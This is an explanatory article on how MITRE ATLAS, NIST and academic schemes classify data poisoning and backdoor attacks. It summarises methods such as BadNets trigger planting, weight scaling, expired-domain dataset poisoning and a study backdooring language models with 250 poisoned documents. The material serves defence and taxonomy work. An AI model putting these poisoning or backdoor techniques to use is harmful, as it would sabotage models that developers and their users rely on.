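# How threat taxonomies classify data poisoning and backdoor attacks on machine learning systems

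## How data poisoning and backdoor attacks work

Data poisoning and backdoor attacks sabotage a machine learning model, usually before anyone uses it. In training data poisoning, an attacker changes the data or labels a model learns from so that the trained model misbehaves. A learned backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, phrase or condition, called the trigger. Attackers often poison data to plant a backdoor, so people tend to treat the two as one subject. But poisoning is a method of attack, while a backdoor is a behaviour of the trained model, and some of the disagreement among published lists of AI attacks comes from that difference.

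### Training, and who supplies the parts

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, most of which are weights. To train a classifier, a developer starts with examples whose answers are known, such as photographs of road signs labelled by type. The training program compares the model's output with each label, computes the size of the error, called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. In symbols, training looks for the parameters Θ that minimise the sum of L(F(x; Θ), z) over all training examples, where x is an input, z its label, F the model and L the loss. Every example enters this sum in the same way, so training also fits the model to any examples an attacker has planted.

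The developer then measures accuracy on a validation set of examples kept out of training. This is the standard check on a finished model, and a model with a well-made backdoor passes it.

Most developers rely on data or models that other people made. A language model usually begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict text using an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. Other people then fine-tune it, continuing its training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task or style of behaviour. Fine-tuning starts from the existing parameters, so the fine-tuned model can inherit their flaws. The web collections are far too large for anyone to read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words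 or pieces of words) of training text. It also notes that some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and that anyone who later buys one of those domains can change what the next developer downloads.

How much an attacker can do depends on what the victim gets from outside sources. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes cases in which a user adopts a third party's dataset, rents a third party's training platform, or downloads a third party's finished model. A malicious dataset supplier controls only the data, which the user can still clean. A malicious platform can alter both the data and the training schedule, and the user can then only repair the returned model. An attacker who supplies a finished model has controlled everything up to the moment of use. The user can filter the inputs, but can modify the model only if its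 files are available.

### A learned backdoor, step by step

Most later work on backdoors builds on the image recognition experiments in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The paper imagines a user who sends a description of the network and the training data to an outside trainer, who returns the parameters. The user then tests the model on data the trainer has never seen and accepts it if the accuracy reaches an agreed level. A malicious trainer therefore has to produce a model that does well on ordinary inputs but gives a wrong answer on inputs that carry the trigger. The trainer also has to build the trigger detector into the weights, because the user has fixed the network's structure and a separate detector can't be added.

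Gu and colleagues first tested the attack on small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the normal images. They copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger and a false label to each copy, and put the copies into the training set. They then trained the network as usual, though in some runs they adjusted settings such as the step size. With the single-pixel trigger, they tried all 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for an honestly trained network, and the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

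The network learned the backdoor through ordinary training. In the training set, the trigger pixel reliably appeared with a particular label, and the network learned that association along with the shapes of the digits. Gu and colleagues found filters in the network's first layer that seemed to respond only to the trigger.

In the road-sign experiment, the researchers added a trigger about the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) to images of stop signs and labeled them as speed-limit signs. A detector without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean images, while the three backdoored detectors averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. When a stop sign carried the trigger, the backdoored detectors reported a speed-limit sign in 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of cases. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the backdoored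 network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

They then tested whether a backdoor would survive if an unsuspecting user retrained part of a backdoored American sign classifier on clean Swedish signs. It survived in a weaker form. The Swedish model scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones, while a model retrained from a network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version, for which the researchers identified the neurons that fired on the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20 before handing the model over. That version scored 68.3% on clean images and 45.1% on triggered ones. The strengthening step edited the weights directly and changed no training data.

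Two measurements describe such a model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs it gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the output the attacker wanted. An invented example shows how little one reveals about the other:

- A tester shows a sign classifier 1,000 clean images and it gets 960 right, a clean accuracy of 96.0%. An honest classifier gets 962. Nobody would investigate that gap.
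- The tester puts the trigger sticker on 200 stop signs. The classifier calls 190 of them speed-limit signs, 6 stop signs and 4 something else. The attack success rate is 190/200, or 95%. (The other 4 are errors, but not the error the attacker wanted.)
- The honest classifier, given the same 200 images, calls 3 of them speed-limit signs. So the sticker isn't confusing in itself, and the difference comes from the backdoor.

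If one sign in a thousand carried the sticker, the backdoored classifier's overall accuracy would fall from 96.0% to about 95.9%. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can only look at averages like this one, which makes backdoors hard to detect.

The same kind of attack works on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data. Each document began as normal text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250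 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. In separate experiments, the team measured how the model behaved on phrases that resembled the trigger, since a backdoor that similar phrases can activate is easier to discover by accident.

That result is strong evidence that a simple backdoor takes little poisoned data to install, but it's weaker evidence about finished products, partly because gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. In a further experiment with a different backdoor, continued training on clean text slowly removed the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the realistic fine-tuning a developer does before release.

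### Poisoning without a backdoor, and a backdoor without poisoned data

Attackers also poison data for other reasons. The oldest of these other attacks, availability poisoning, makes a model perform worse overall. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on spam filters in which researchers added training messages that were marked as spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter then began to block legitimate messages. A developer can usually spot this damage because the model's accuracy drops on ordinary tests.

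Targeted poisoning makes a model err on unmodified inputs chosen by the attacker. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) distinguishes a targeted attack, which gets one particular image classified under the attacker's label, from a backdoor, which does this for any image with the trigger patch on it. A targeted poisoner therefore only has to plant the poisoned examples, while someone using a backdoor must also get the trigger into an input later.

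Some poisoning fits neither description. In *Truth Serum* (2022), the attacker poisons the training data to make the model reveal private information about other people whose data it was trained on.

Model poisoning, the direct alteration of a model's parameters or training process, can produce much the same results as data poisoning. The usual setting is federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send parameter updates to a server that combines them. A malicious participant can send any update. But Vassilev and colleagues report that lowering the shared model's overall accuracy usually requires controlling a large share of the participants, and that most backdoors planted this way fade unless the attackers keep taking part. The table shows the methods of attack and their results.

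| What the attacker changes | Model worse in general | Errors on chosen inputs, no trigger | Learned backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data or labels | Planted spam makes a filter block honest mail | Planted examples put one particular image under a false label | Mislabelled images with a trigger, as in BadNets |
| Parameters or training process | Malicious updates lower a shared model's accuracy | A malicious update alters predictions on a few samples | A malicious update or a weight edit ties a trigger to an output |

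Poisoning is a method of attack, and a backdoor is one possible result. The spam filter attack poisoned data without leaving a backdoor, and an attacker can also create a backdoor without poisoning any data. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) lists three ways to create a backdoor: poisoning the training data, poisoning the data while also interfering with the training process, and modifying the model directly without poisoned data. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) reserves the narrower term "backdoor poisoning attacks" for cases where the attacker can only add samples to the training set. The term is useful because it includes both the method and the result.

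The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) defines "poisoning attack" in its conventional sense as an attack that lowers overall accuracy, and contrasts it with backdoors, which preserve accuracy. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) treats backdoor attacks as a category of data poisoning, alongside untargeted and targeted attacks. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) classifies backdoor attacks as targeted poisoning, on the grounds that they also depend on specific inputs. Vassilev and colleagues count model poisoning as a form of poisoning, so under their definition a backdoor made by editing weights is a poisoning attack. None of these definitions is wrong, but a reader who applies one document's definition to another will draw wrong conclusions. The claim that neither term contains the other holds most clearly when "poisoning"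 means training data poisoning.

### Backdoors in code

AI systems can also have code backdoors, as in ordinary computer security. A code backdoor is malicious code hidden in software or in a model file, and it does not depend on anything the model has learned. Some formats for saving models can hold instructions that a computer executes when someone loads the file. Even if the model itself is sound, the attacker's code can then do anything the user's account on that machine can do.

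A model with a learned backdoor performs the same arithmetic as a clean model, but with different numbers, so a virus scanner has no malicious code to recognise. Vassilev and colleagues write that scanning model files for vulnerabilities helps with some supply-chain risks, but that new methods are needed to find what model poisoning leaves behind. Likewise, cleaning a training set does not remove malicious code from a downloaded file.

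Some attacks fall between these categories. Vassilev and colleagues describe one in which an attacker tampers with the random numbers a training program uses, lowering the model's accuracy on chosen classes. The attacker interferes with the software, but the resulting damage is in the model's weights. They also use "model poisoning" for cases where suppliers put malicious code into a model or its components, so the term covers some code attacks, though elsewhere it refers to attacks on parameters.

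### What a threat taxonomy does

A threat taxonomy names kinds of attack and relates them to one another, so that the people who build, test and regulate systems can tell whether they are talking about the same thing. Vassilev and colleagues intend theirs as a common language for later standards and guides. Unlike an animal, which belongs to one species, an attack can be classified in several ways, because any of its features can serve as the basis for sorting.

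If a driver-assistance company downloads the backdoored sign classifier, the attack can be described in several ways. One description lists the attacker's steps: preparing a model, publishing it and waiting for a victim to install it. Another classifies the attack by its goal, as a violation of integrity, because the system gives the attacker's answer instead of the right one. Others identify the component attacked (the model's weights), the route (a supplier of ready-made models) or the harm (a car that drives through a stop sign). All of these descriptions are true, but a risk manager and an incident investigator will want different ones.

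Small changes in the assumed scenario can also change an attack's category. Li and colleagues describe BadNets as an attack in which someone releases a poisoned dataset for victims to train on, whereas in the original the attacker trains the model and may even set its weights by hand. The poisoned images could be identical in both versions, but a scheme based on the attacker's powers would put the two versions in different categories. Some attacks also appear several times within NIST's taxonomy for generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) because the same technique serves several goals.

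Published frameworks mostly classify attacks in one of three ways. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, sorts them in its ATLAS database by the attacker's steps. NIST sorts them by the attacker's goal and capabilities. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and European rules start from the risk to be managed. The three approaches differ on whether a poisoned model counts as persistence, meaning a foothold that outlasts restarts and changed passwords, and on whether the supply chain is a route for attacks or a category of attack.

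## How MITRE ATLAS classifies by the attacker's steps

MITRE's ATLAS database (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE, Microsoft and several other organisations published in October 2020. Its design is based on ATT&CK, MITRE's database of how intruders attack ordinary computer networks. Security teams already used ATT&CK's terms to describe break-ins, so a matrix of the same form let them record an attack on a model without learning a new scheme.

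ATLAS is still much smaller than ATT&CK. The enterprise part of ATT&CK had 227 techniques in the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), while ATLAS had 84 in November 2025, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. ATLAS also changes quickly. MITRE rewrote several poisoning entries in release 2026.07 of *ATLAS* (2026), and some copies still in circulation predate that release.

### Tactics and techniques

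A tactic is the attacker's purpose at one step, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Under the tactic Initial Access, for instance, the attacker tries to get into the system, and one technique is to compromise something the victim downloads. Each technique has an identifier such as AML.T0020, or T0020 for short. Narrower versions, called sub-techniques, add a suffix, as in T0018.000.

The July release has sixteen tactics, and MITRE links fourteen of them to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to attacking models. AI Model Access covers ways of getting access to a model, from full knowledge of its internals to ordinary use of a product that contains it. AI Attack Staging covers preparation against a particular model, such as training a stand-in to practise on, poisoning the target or crafting inputs that will fool it. The matrix lists the tactics in a rough order, from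 Reconnaissance and Resource Development (getting the accounts, servers or data the attack will need), through Initial Access and Persistence, to Exfiltration (stealing data) and Impact (damage).

An attack that mixes AI techniques with ordinary ones shows most clearly why it helps to sort this way. In 2020 Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses, set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The team researched the target model, entered the network with a valid account, found the model file and its training data, and copied them out by conventional means. It used the stolen model offline to craft inputs that the model would get wrong. It then reached the live model through an exposed interface, checked that the inputs worked, and used them. MITRE records this as eight steps, the first four of which are roughly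 the same as in an ordinary theft of company files.

A catalogue that sorts AI attacks by kind would probably file the whole exercise under evasion, which means altering an input so that a trained model errs. That is accurate but leaves out the login and the theft, which a security team may have had a better chance of noticing than the crafted inputs. With ATLAS, an investigator who finds one step can look for the others. If a model file has left the network, someone may be preparing inputs against it. If a sticker has fooled a sign classifier, someone may have planted a backdoor, and the investigator can trace how the model entered the company. This approach suits poisoning because the planting and the harm can happen far apart in time and in different organisations.

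MITRE makes a related argument from a 2020 case at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. A misconfigured code repository let an outside researcher register an account and reach the company's production credentials and storage keys. MITRE reports no poisoning in this case. It argues that anyone with access to the training data could have made the deployed model misclassify whatever they chose, and that AI security should therefore rest on ordinary measures such as limited permissions and multi-factor authentication. A scheme that starts with the poisoned data would leave out the misconfiguration that gave access to the data.

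### The entries for poisoning and backdoors

ATLAS has no single entry for a backdoor attack. It has entries for the things an attacker does to carry one out.

In Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (T0115), an attacker puts a poisoned dataset, model or agent tool (a program or service that an AI agent can call) where other people will download it. MITRE files this under Resource Development because the attacker is still preparing. AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010) covers the stage when something malicious enters the victim's system through components taken from others. Its sub-techniques are named for what carried the attack: hardware, software, data, a model, a container registry (a store of packaged software) or an agent tool.

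Training Data Poisoning (T0020) covers adding, removing or altering training examples, changing their labels, and manipulating how a developer collects data or feedback. MITRE lists results including errors on chosen targets, biased or unsafe behaviour, generally worse performance, and backdoors. It assigns the technique to the Persistence tactic, presumably because the behaviour can stay in the trained model after the poisoned data is gone, though it is debatable whether that amounts to a foothold.

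Manipulate AI Model (T0018) covers changes to the model itself or to the files that come with it. It has four sub-techniques, and they are quite different from one another:

- Poison AI Model (T0018.000) means changing the weights, whether by editing them, training on poisoned data, fine-tuning further or interfering with training in some other way.
- Modify AI Model Architecture (T0018.001) means adding or removing parts of the network. An attacker can insert a second small network that watches for a trigger, an option that the malicious trainer in BadNets did not have.
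- Embed Malware (T0018.002) means hiding a program in the model file. This is a code backdoor.
- Modify Prompt Construction Logic (T0018.003) means altering the template or settings that assemble the text a language model receives. A model file can include this logic alongside the weights, so an attacker can slip in hidden instructions and leave the weights exactly as they were.

Insert Backdoor Trigger (T0043.004) is the later act of putting the trigger into an input. Two further entries describe damage. Erode AI Model Integrity (T0031) means degrading a model until its owners lose confidence in it and waste time and money on repairs. Erode Dataset Integrity (T0059) is the same sort of damage done to a dataset. It applies even if no one trains a model on the data, because people who find the errors still have to correct them. The word "integrity" can mislead here, because researchers who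 classify attacks by goal would call a general loss of performance an availability problem.

The table lists the tactics MITRE assigns in the July release. "All" means predictive, generative and agentic AI. In agentic AI, a model takes actions through tools.

| Technique | Tactic or tactics | Types of AI | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (T0115) | Resource Development | All | Realized |
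| AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010) | Initial Access | All | Realized |
| Manipulate AI Model (T0018) | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | All | Realized |
| Poison AI Model (T0018.000) | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | All | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI Model Architecture (T0018.001) | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | All | Demonstrated |
| Embed Malware (T0018.002) | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | All | Realized |
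| Modify Prompt Construction Logic (T0018.003) | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Generative, agentic | Demonstrated |
| Training Data Poisoning (T0020) | Persistence | All | Realized |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger (T0043.004) | AI Attack Staging | Predictive | Demonstrated |
| Erode AI Model Integrity (T0031) | Impact | All | Realized |
| Erode Dataset Integrity (T0059) | Impact | All | Demonstrated |

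Two of these entries overlap. Someone who slips mislabelled stop signs into a training set has poisoned training data (T0020), but MITRE also lists training on poisoned data as one way to poison a model (T0018.000). Neither definition includes a rule for choosing between them. The choice matters because T0018.000 can count as AI Attack Staging and T0020 can't. One sensible rule would be to use T0020 when the victim trains the model and T0018.000 when the attacker does. BadNets as Gu and colleagues ran it would then be T0018.000, and the version in which someone releases a poisoned dataset would be T0020. This rule is an inference from the wording, and two careful analysts could code the same incident differently.

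MITRE marks Insert Backdoor Trigger and its parent technique, Craft Adversarial Data (T0043), for predictive AI only, but it marks both poisoning entries for generative AI as well. The language models that Souly and colleagues poisoned produced gibberish after a trigger phrase, so an analyst coding that attack would find an entry for planting the backdoor but no matching one for triggering it. The closest generative entry is LLM Prompt Injection (T0051), which covers prompts that make a language model act in unintended ways. It fits poorly because a prompt injection typically gives the model new instructions, whereas a trigger phrase activates behaviour that someone trained into the model earlier.

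This looks like a gap in the marking rather than a considered view that language models have no triggers, since MITRE's definition of T0020 includes backdoors "activated by specific inputs". The trigger entry uses the term "perceptual trigger", which suits a sticker on a road sign better than a phrase in a prompt, and MITRE has probably not updated it for language models.

### What the maturity labels show

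Each technique also has a maturity label. Feasible means, roughly, that research indicates the technique would work. Demonstrated means that someone has carried it out in an exercise against a realistic system, and Realized means that attackers have used it in a real attack. The ATLAS case studies, which MITRE sorts into exercises and incidents, fit this reading. The techniques in the Tay incident, described below, are all labeled Realized. Modify AI Model Architecture and Insert Backdoor Trigger, which appear in an exercise on mobile apps, are labeled Demonstrated.

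A quick reading of the labels makes learned backdoors look more common in practice than the evidence supports. Manipulate AI Model is labeled Realized, but only one of its four sub-techniques, Embed Malware, shares that label. The other three, including Poison AI Model, are only labeled Demonstrated. The parent technique's label therefore reflects malicious code in model files. Two other entries labeled Realized have a similar problem, because MITRE defines publishing a poisoned model (T0115.001) and receiving one through the supply chain (T0010.003) broadly enough to include malware as well as altered weights.

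ATLAS also labels Training Data Poisoning as Realized, but that entry covers every kind of training data poisoning, and the Tay incident, which involved no trigger, is enough to justify the label. Insert Backdoor Trigger, the only entry specific to backdoors, is labeled Demonstrated. The labels therefore give no evidence that an attacker has used a learned backdoor against a real victim. They aren't strong evidence that nobody has, either, because a victim might never notice a well-made backdoor, let alone report it.

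Publishing poisoned datasets (T0115.000) is also marked only as Demonstrated. In the most relevant ATLAS exercise, researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, NVIDIA and elsewhere examined 10 popular datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. For each, they found enough expired domains for sale to carry out a poisoning attack. MITRE gives buying such domains its own entry under Resource Development (T0008.002). The exercise showed that the attack was possible but did not show that anyone hostile had carried it out.

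ATLAS also labels each step separately rather than the attack as a whole. For example, it labels Embed Malware as Realized, but taking over an entire machine through a malicious model or dataset (T0112.001) as only Feasible.

### The Tay chatbot

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It used its conversations with the public as training data, and users of the message board 4chan organised to feed it abuse. Tay began to produce similar language towards other people. Microsoft took it down within 24 hours of launch and apologised. The ATLAS case study of Tay dates from October 2020 and is one of the oldest in the collection. In it, MITRE codes the incident as four steps.

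| Step | What happened | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Users exchanged messages with Tay on Twitter | AI-Enabled Product or Service (T0047) | AI Model Access |
| 2 | They exploited the loop that turned conversations into training data | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (T0010.002) | Initial Access |
| 3 | They repeatedly fed Tay racist and offensive language, using a "repeat after me" command | Training Data Poisoning (T0020) | Persistence |
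| 4 | Tay produced such language unprompted to innocent users | Erode AI Model Integrity (T0031) | Impact |

Coding the attack in steps helps show that the design was weakest at step 2, because Microsoft had given the public a way to write Tay's training data. A headline about a racist chatbot describes only step 4, and a developer who reads only that might add a filter for offensive output.

Other parts of the coding fit the case only loosely. No supplier stood between the attackers and Microsoft, and any user could tweet at Tay, so "supply chain" and "initial access" mean less here than in an ordinary intrusion. The case study also puts AI Model Access before Initial Access, the reverse of their order in the matrix. The matrix's sixteen columns are better understood as a typical order, while the steps of a case study follow the order in which things happened.

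The evidence for step 3 is thinner than the label Training Data Poisoning suggests. A chatbot can repeat a sentence on command without learning from it, so the label fits only if the repeated language also skewed Tay's dataset and led it to produce such language on its own. MITRE asserts that this happened, and it's plausible given how Tay worked, but the case study doesn't measure how far the model changed or show which of the offensive posts were mere repetition.

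MITRE assigns step 4 of the Tay case to T0031, which mainly covers poor performance and wasted effort, but the harm in this case was abuse of the public and embarrassment for Microsoft. MITRE has had separate entries for reputational and societal harm since 2023, but did not use them when it last revised the case in August 2025.

### What changed in July 2026

For most of the time T0020 has existed, its definition didn't describe the Tay incident very well. D3FEND, MITRE's database of defensive techniques, still has the old wording on a page titled with the technique's name, *Poison Training Data*. It describes an attacker who modifies data or labels to embed vulnerabilities in a model and later activates them with a backdoor trigger. The Tay and spam filter attacks used no trigger, and neither do other attacks that only make a model worse.

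The July release renamed the technique Training Data Poisoning and widened it. Backdoors are now one result among several, and the definition includes the manipulation of feedback and data collection, which is what happened to Tay. This is a clear improvement because it matches the definition to what researchers mean by data poisoning and to how MITRE had already been using the identifier. However, the new text mentions triggered backdoors without the old text's link to Insert Backdoor Trigger.

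Copies of ATLAS from before July also list T0020 under two tactics, Resource Development and Persistence. The new release lists it only under Persistence, probably because T0115, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, now covers the preparatory steps. Publishing a poisoned dataset (T0019) and publishing a poisoned model (T0058) used to be separate techniques, and are now sub-techniques of T0115 alongside a third for agent tools. The new arrangement is tidier because it separates the attacker's preparations from the corruption of the victim's training data.

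The new sub-technique for prompt-construction logic (T0018.003) also broadens what counts as a manipulated model. MITRE now defines Manipulate AI Model to include a model's "bundled components", and notes that a manipulated artifact may behave normally until it meets selected inputs or conditions. This describes a backdoor, and the definition no longer requires any change to the weights. A tampered template doesn't fit neatly under either a learned backdoor or a code backdoor, because the model learned nothing and the attacker needs no flaw in the software, which processes the template as designed.

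These revisions cause problems for people who cite ATLAS. A threat report that refers to T0019 or T0058 now refers to a number missing from the current list. For a time, MITRE's own D3FEND database still showed the page for T0019, *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, after the July release of ATLAS had dropped it. Recent entries can disappear too. Vectra AI reports that version 5.4.0, in February 2026, added the techniques "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool" and "Escape to Host". By July the first had been absorbed into T0115. Its original number was probably T0104, which is now vacant, since Escape to Host is T0105.

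A missing number at least tells the reader that something has changed. T0020 is more troublesome, because it kept its number while its meaning grew. An analyst who counts incidents coded T0020 over several years could see a rise after July 2026 that comes entirely from the wider definition. The July release isn't even consistent with itself on the name, since the sub-technique for compromised data (T0010.002) still calls T0020 "Poison Training Data". Anyone who uses these identifiers should record the release along with them. (Even the numbering of releases has changed, from versions such as 5.4.0 to dates such as 2026.07.)

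The layout of the file has also changed. In an older copy, CIRCL's *mitre atlas attack pattern*, each technique's entry includes its tactic. In the July file, the tactics are in a separate list of relationships, far below the descriptions. A person or program that copies only the description of T0020 gets a good account of poisoning but not its place in an attack, which is what ATLAS is meant to show.

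ATLAS's maintainers also have to keep up with changes to ATT&CK. According to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK has split its Defense Evasion tactic. ATLAS still had the undivided tactic in July, and that tactic includes some techniques that matter for poisoning, such as building up a good reputation for an account before using it to distribute something malicious (T0111). Until the two frameworks agree, a team that uses both has to match the tactics in one to those in the other.

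### What the steps are worth

The scheme's best feature is that one technique can have several purposes. Evade AI Model (T0015), for example, means getting a model to misjudge its input. A man used it to pass an identity check by wearing wigs that matched forged identity documents, which MITRE codes as Initial Access. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky used it to get malware past a detector, which is coded as Defense Evasion. In the Azure exercise it was the final, damaging step, so it is coded as Impact. A scheme that allowed each technique only one purpose would misclassify two of these three cases.

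An attacker may prepare a poisoned model before approaching any victim, or may tamper with a model that a victim already runs. T0018 can describe either case because it belongs to both AI Attack Staging and Persistence. Someone still has to choose between the two tactics in each case, and the choices are not always convincing.

The exercise on mobile apps is a good test because it's a complete backdoor attack. Researchers searched Google's app store for apps with models inside them, extracted the models, and developed a "neural payload", which combines a small network that detects a visual trigger with logic that overrides the original model's output when the trigger appears. They inserted the payload into the compiled models, repackaged the apps and checked that the payload worked. They found 54 vulnerable apps, including some that authenticate faces or recognise banknotes. To harm anyone,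 an attacker would still have to get an altered app onto a victim's phone and show the trigger to its camera.

MITRE codes this attack in ten steps under seven tactics. It files the fifth step, inserting the payload, under Persistence, and the seventh, when the altered app would reach the victim's phone, under Initial Access. Taken literally, this order means the attacker keeps a foothold in a system before getting into it. AI Attack Staging was available for the fifth step and would have made more sense, since the researchers were working on their own copies.

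Because the attack is split into ten steps, a reader who looks up any one of them will also see only part of it. Each case study records how the steps connect, so an investigator following a particular incident can see the whole sequence and find which steps are missing from their own evidence. The classification is less useful to someone who wants to know how common backdoor attacks are, or whether a product is exposed to them. Searching for T0020 would return Tay, which had no backdoor, and miss the mobile apps, where the researchers poisoned no training data.

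## How NIST and researchers classify by the attacker's goal and powers

People who design defences against poisoning usually want to know what errors the attacker is trying to cause and what the attacker can change. They care less about the order of events, which an ATLAS case study records. Researchers were already sorting attacks by the attacker's goals and powers in 2006, when the systems at risk were mostly spam filters and intrusion detectors, and NIST's March 2025 taxonomy still uses much of their vocabulary.

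### The three axes

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, took as their example a system that learns to tell normal network traffic from intrusions. They reserved the word "attack" for something aimed at the learner, and "intrusion" for something aimed at a computer system. Breaking into the server that stores the training data would therefore be an intrusion, which their scheme doesn't classify. They described attacks along three axes:

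- Influence. A causative attack alters training through the data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for mistakes the system already makes.
- Security violation. An integrity attack gets harmful input accepted as harmless, which is a false negative. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system is no longer usable.
- Specificity. A targeted attack concerns one input or a few, and an indiscriminate attack concerns any of a broad class. This axis is a continuous scale.

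*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) narrowed the second axis by defining availability attacks as those that work mainly through false positives, which are harmless inputs that the system blocks. The three axes are independent and have two values each, so they give eight classes of attack.

Their example of a causative integrity attack is a spammer who plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends innocent mail that reads "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks at single words but not their order can't tell the two apart. If it learns from the innocent message that this mix of words is legitimate, it lets the advertisement through. The attack is targeted if the spammer has one particular message to send, and indiscriminate if any of many variants would do.

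The influence axis can be described using two distributions, that of the training data (P_T) and that of the data the model receives in use (P_E). Training minimises error on the training data, which is a good guide to future error only if P_T = P_E, and most learning methods assume this. A causative attacker breaks the assumption by changing P_T, and an exploratory attacker can break it by changing P_E. Barreno and colleagues treat the result as a game in which the influence axis determines the order of moves and the other two axes determine the defender's losses. An integrity attack attaches high losses to false negatives, and a targeted attack concentrates the losses on a few inputs.

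The table applies the 2010 definitions to the main kinds of poisoning. The last row is an inference, because backdoor attacks on neural networks came later.

| Attack | Influence | Security violation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning: a spam filter learns to block ordinary mail | Causative | Availability | Indiscriminate |
| Targeted poisoning: the filter lets one chosen spam through | Causative | Integrity | Targeted |
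| Targeted poisoning: the filter blocks one chosen honest message | Causative | Availability | Targeted |
| Learned backdoor: a malware detector passes any file with the trigger | Causative, then a crafted input | Integrity | Unclear |

Backdoor attacks are hard to place on these axes. The attacker changes P_T by planting the trigger in the training data, then changes P_E by putting the trigger into an input, so the attack falls into both categories of the influence axis. Its specificity is also hard to classify, because any malicious file can carry the trigger, which suggests an indiscriminate attack, but files without it are unaffected. The influence axis also mentions only training data, so it doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights, as Gu and colleagues did to strengthen their road-sign backdoor.

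### NIST's five dimensions

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system (predictive or generative), the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They divide the stages mainly into training and deployment, and define poisoning broadly as an attack during training.

NIST recognises three attacker goals for predictive AI. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. An integrity violation makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce the predictions the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the training data or the model. For generative AI, NIST adds misuse enablement, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on how the system is used.

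NIST lists six attacker capabilities for predictive AI. Five are control over the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use, the source code, and the queries the attacker can send. The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction, because the attacker can supply training examples but can't choose their labels. This happens with malware detectors, where anyone can submit a file to a shared threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus tools decide whether it is labeled malicious. Attacks that work under this restriction are called clean-label attacks.

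The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings, to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most query the model. Everything in between is grey-box.

The two versions of the BadNets attack differ only in the attacker's capability and knowledge. A malicious trainer controls the source code and parameters and has white-box knowledge, while someone who publishes a poisoned dataset controls only examples and labels and may know little about the victim's model. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test inputs.

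NIST's scheme has no separate axis for specificity. Instead, "targeted" is part of the name of a class that NIST places under integrity. Poisoning a spam filter so that it blocks one legitimate message is therefore an availability attack according to Barreno and colleagues, but probably an integrity attack according to NIST.

### Poisoning classes for predictive AI

Vassilev and colleagues divide poisoning of predictive models into availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning.

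Availability poisoning degrades a model on all inputs. In the first known poisoning attack, from 2006, researchers fed misleading network traffic to a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. The simplest method since then is label flipping, in which the attacker adds examples with wrong labels, though these may have to make up a large share of the training set. More efficient attacks solve a two-level optimisation problem. The attacker looks for a set of poisoned examples P that maximises the model's error L(V; Θ*) on some clean examples V. The trained parameters Θ* are those that minimise the loss on the training data with P added, so the attacker has to predict the outcome of the victim's training for every candidate P. This may require white-box knowledge. With less knowledge, the attacker can train a stand-in model, solve the problem for that model, and hope the poison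 also works on the victim's.

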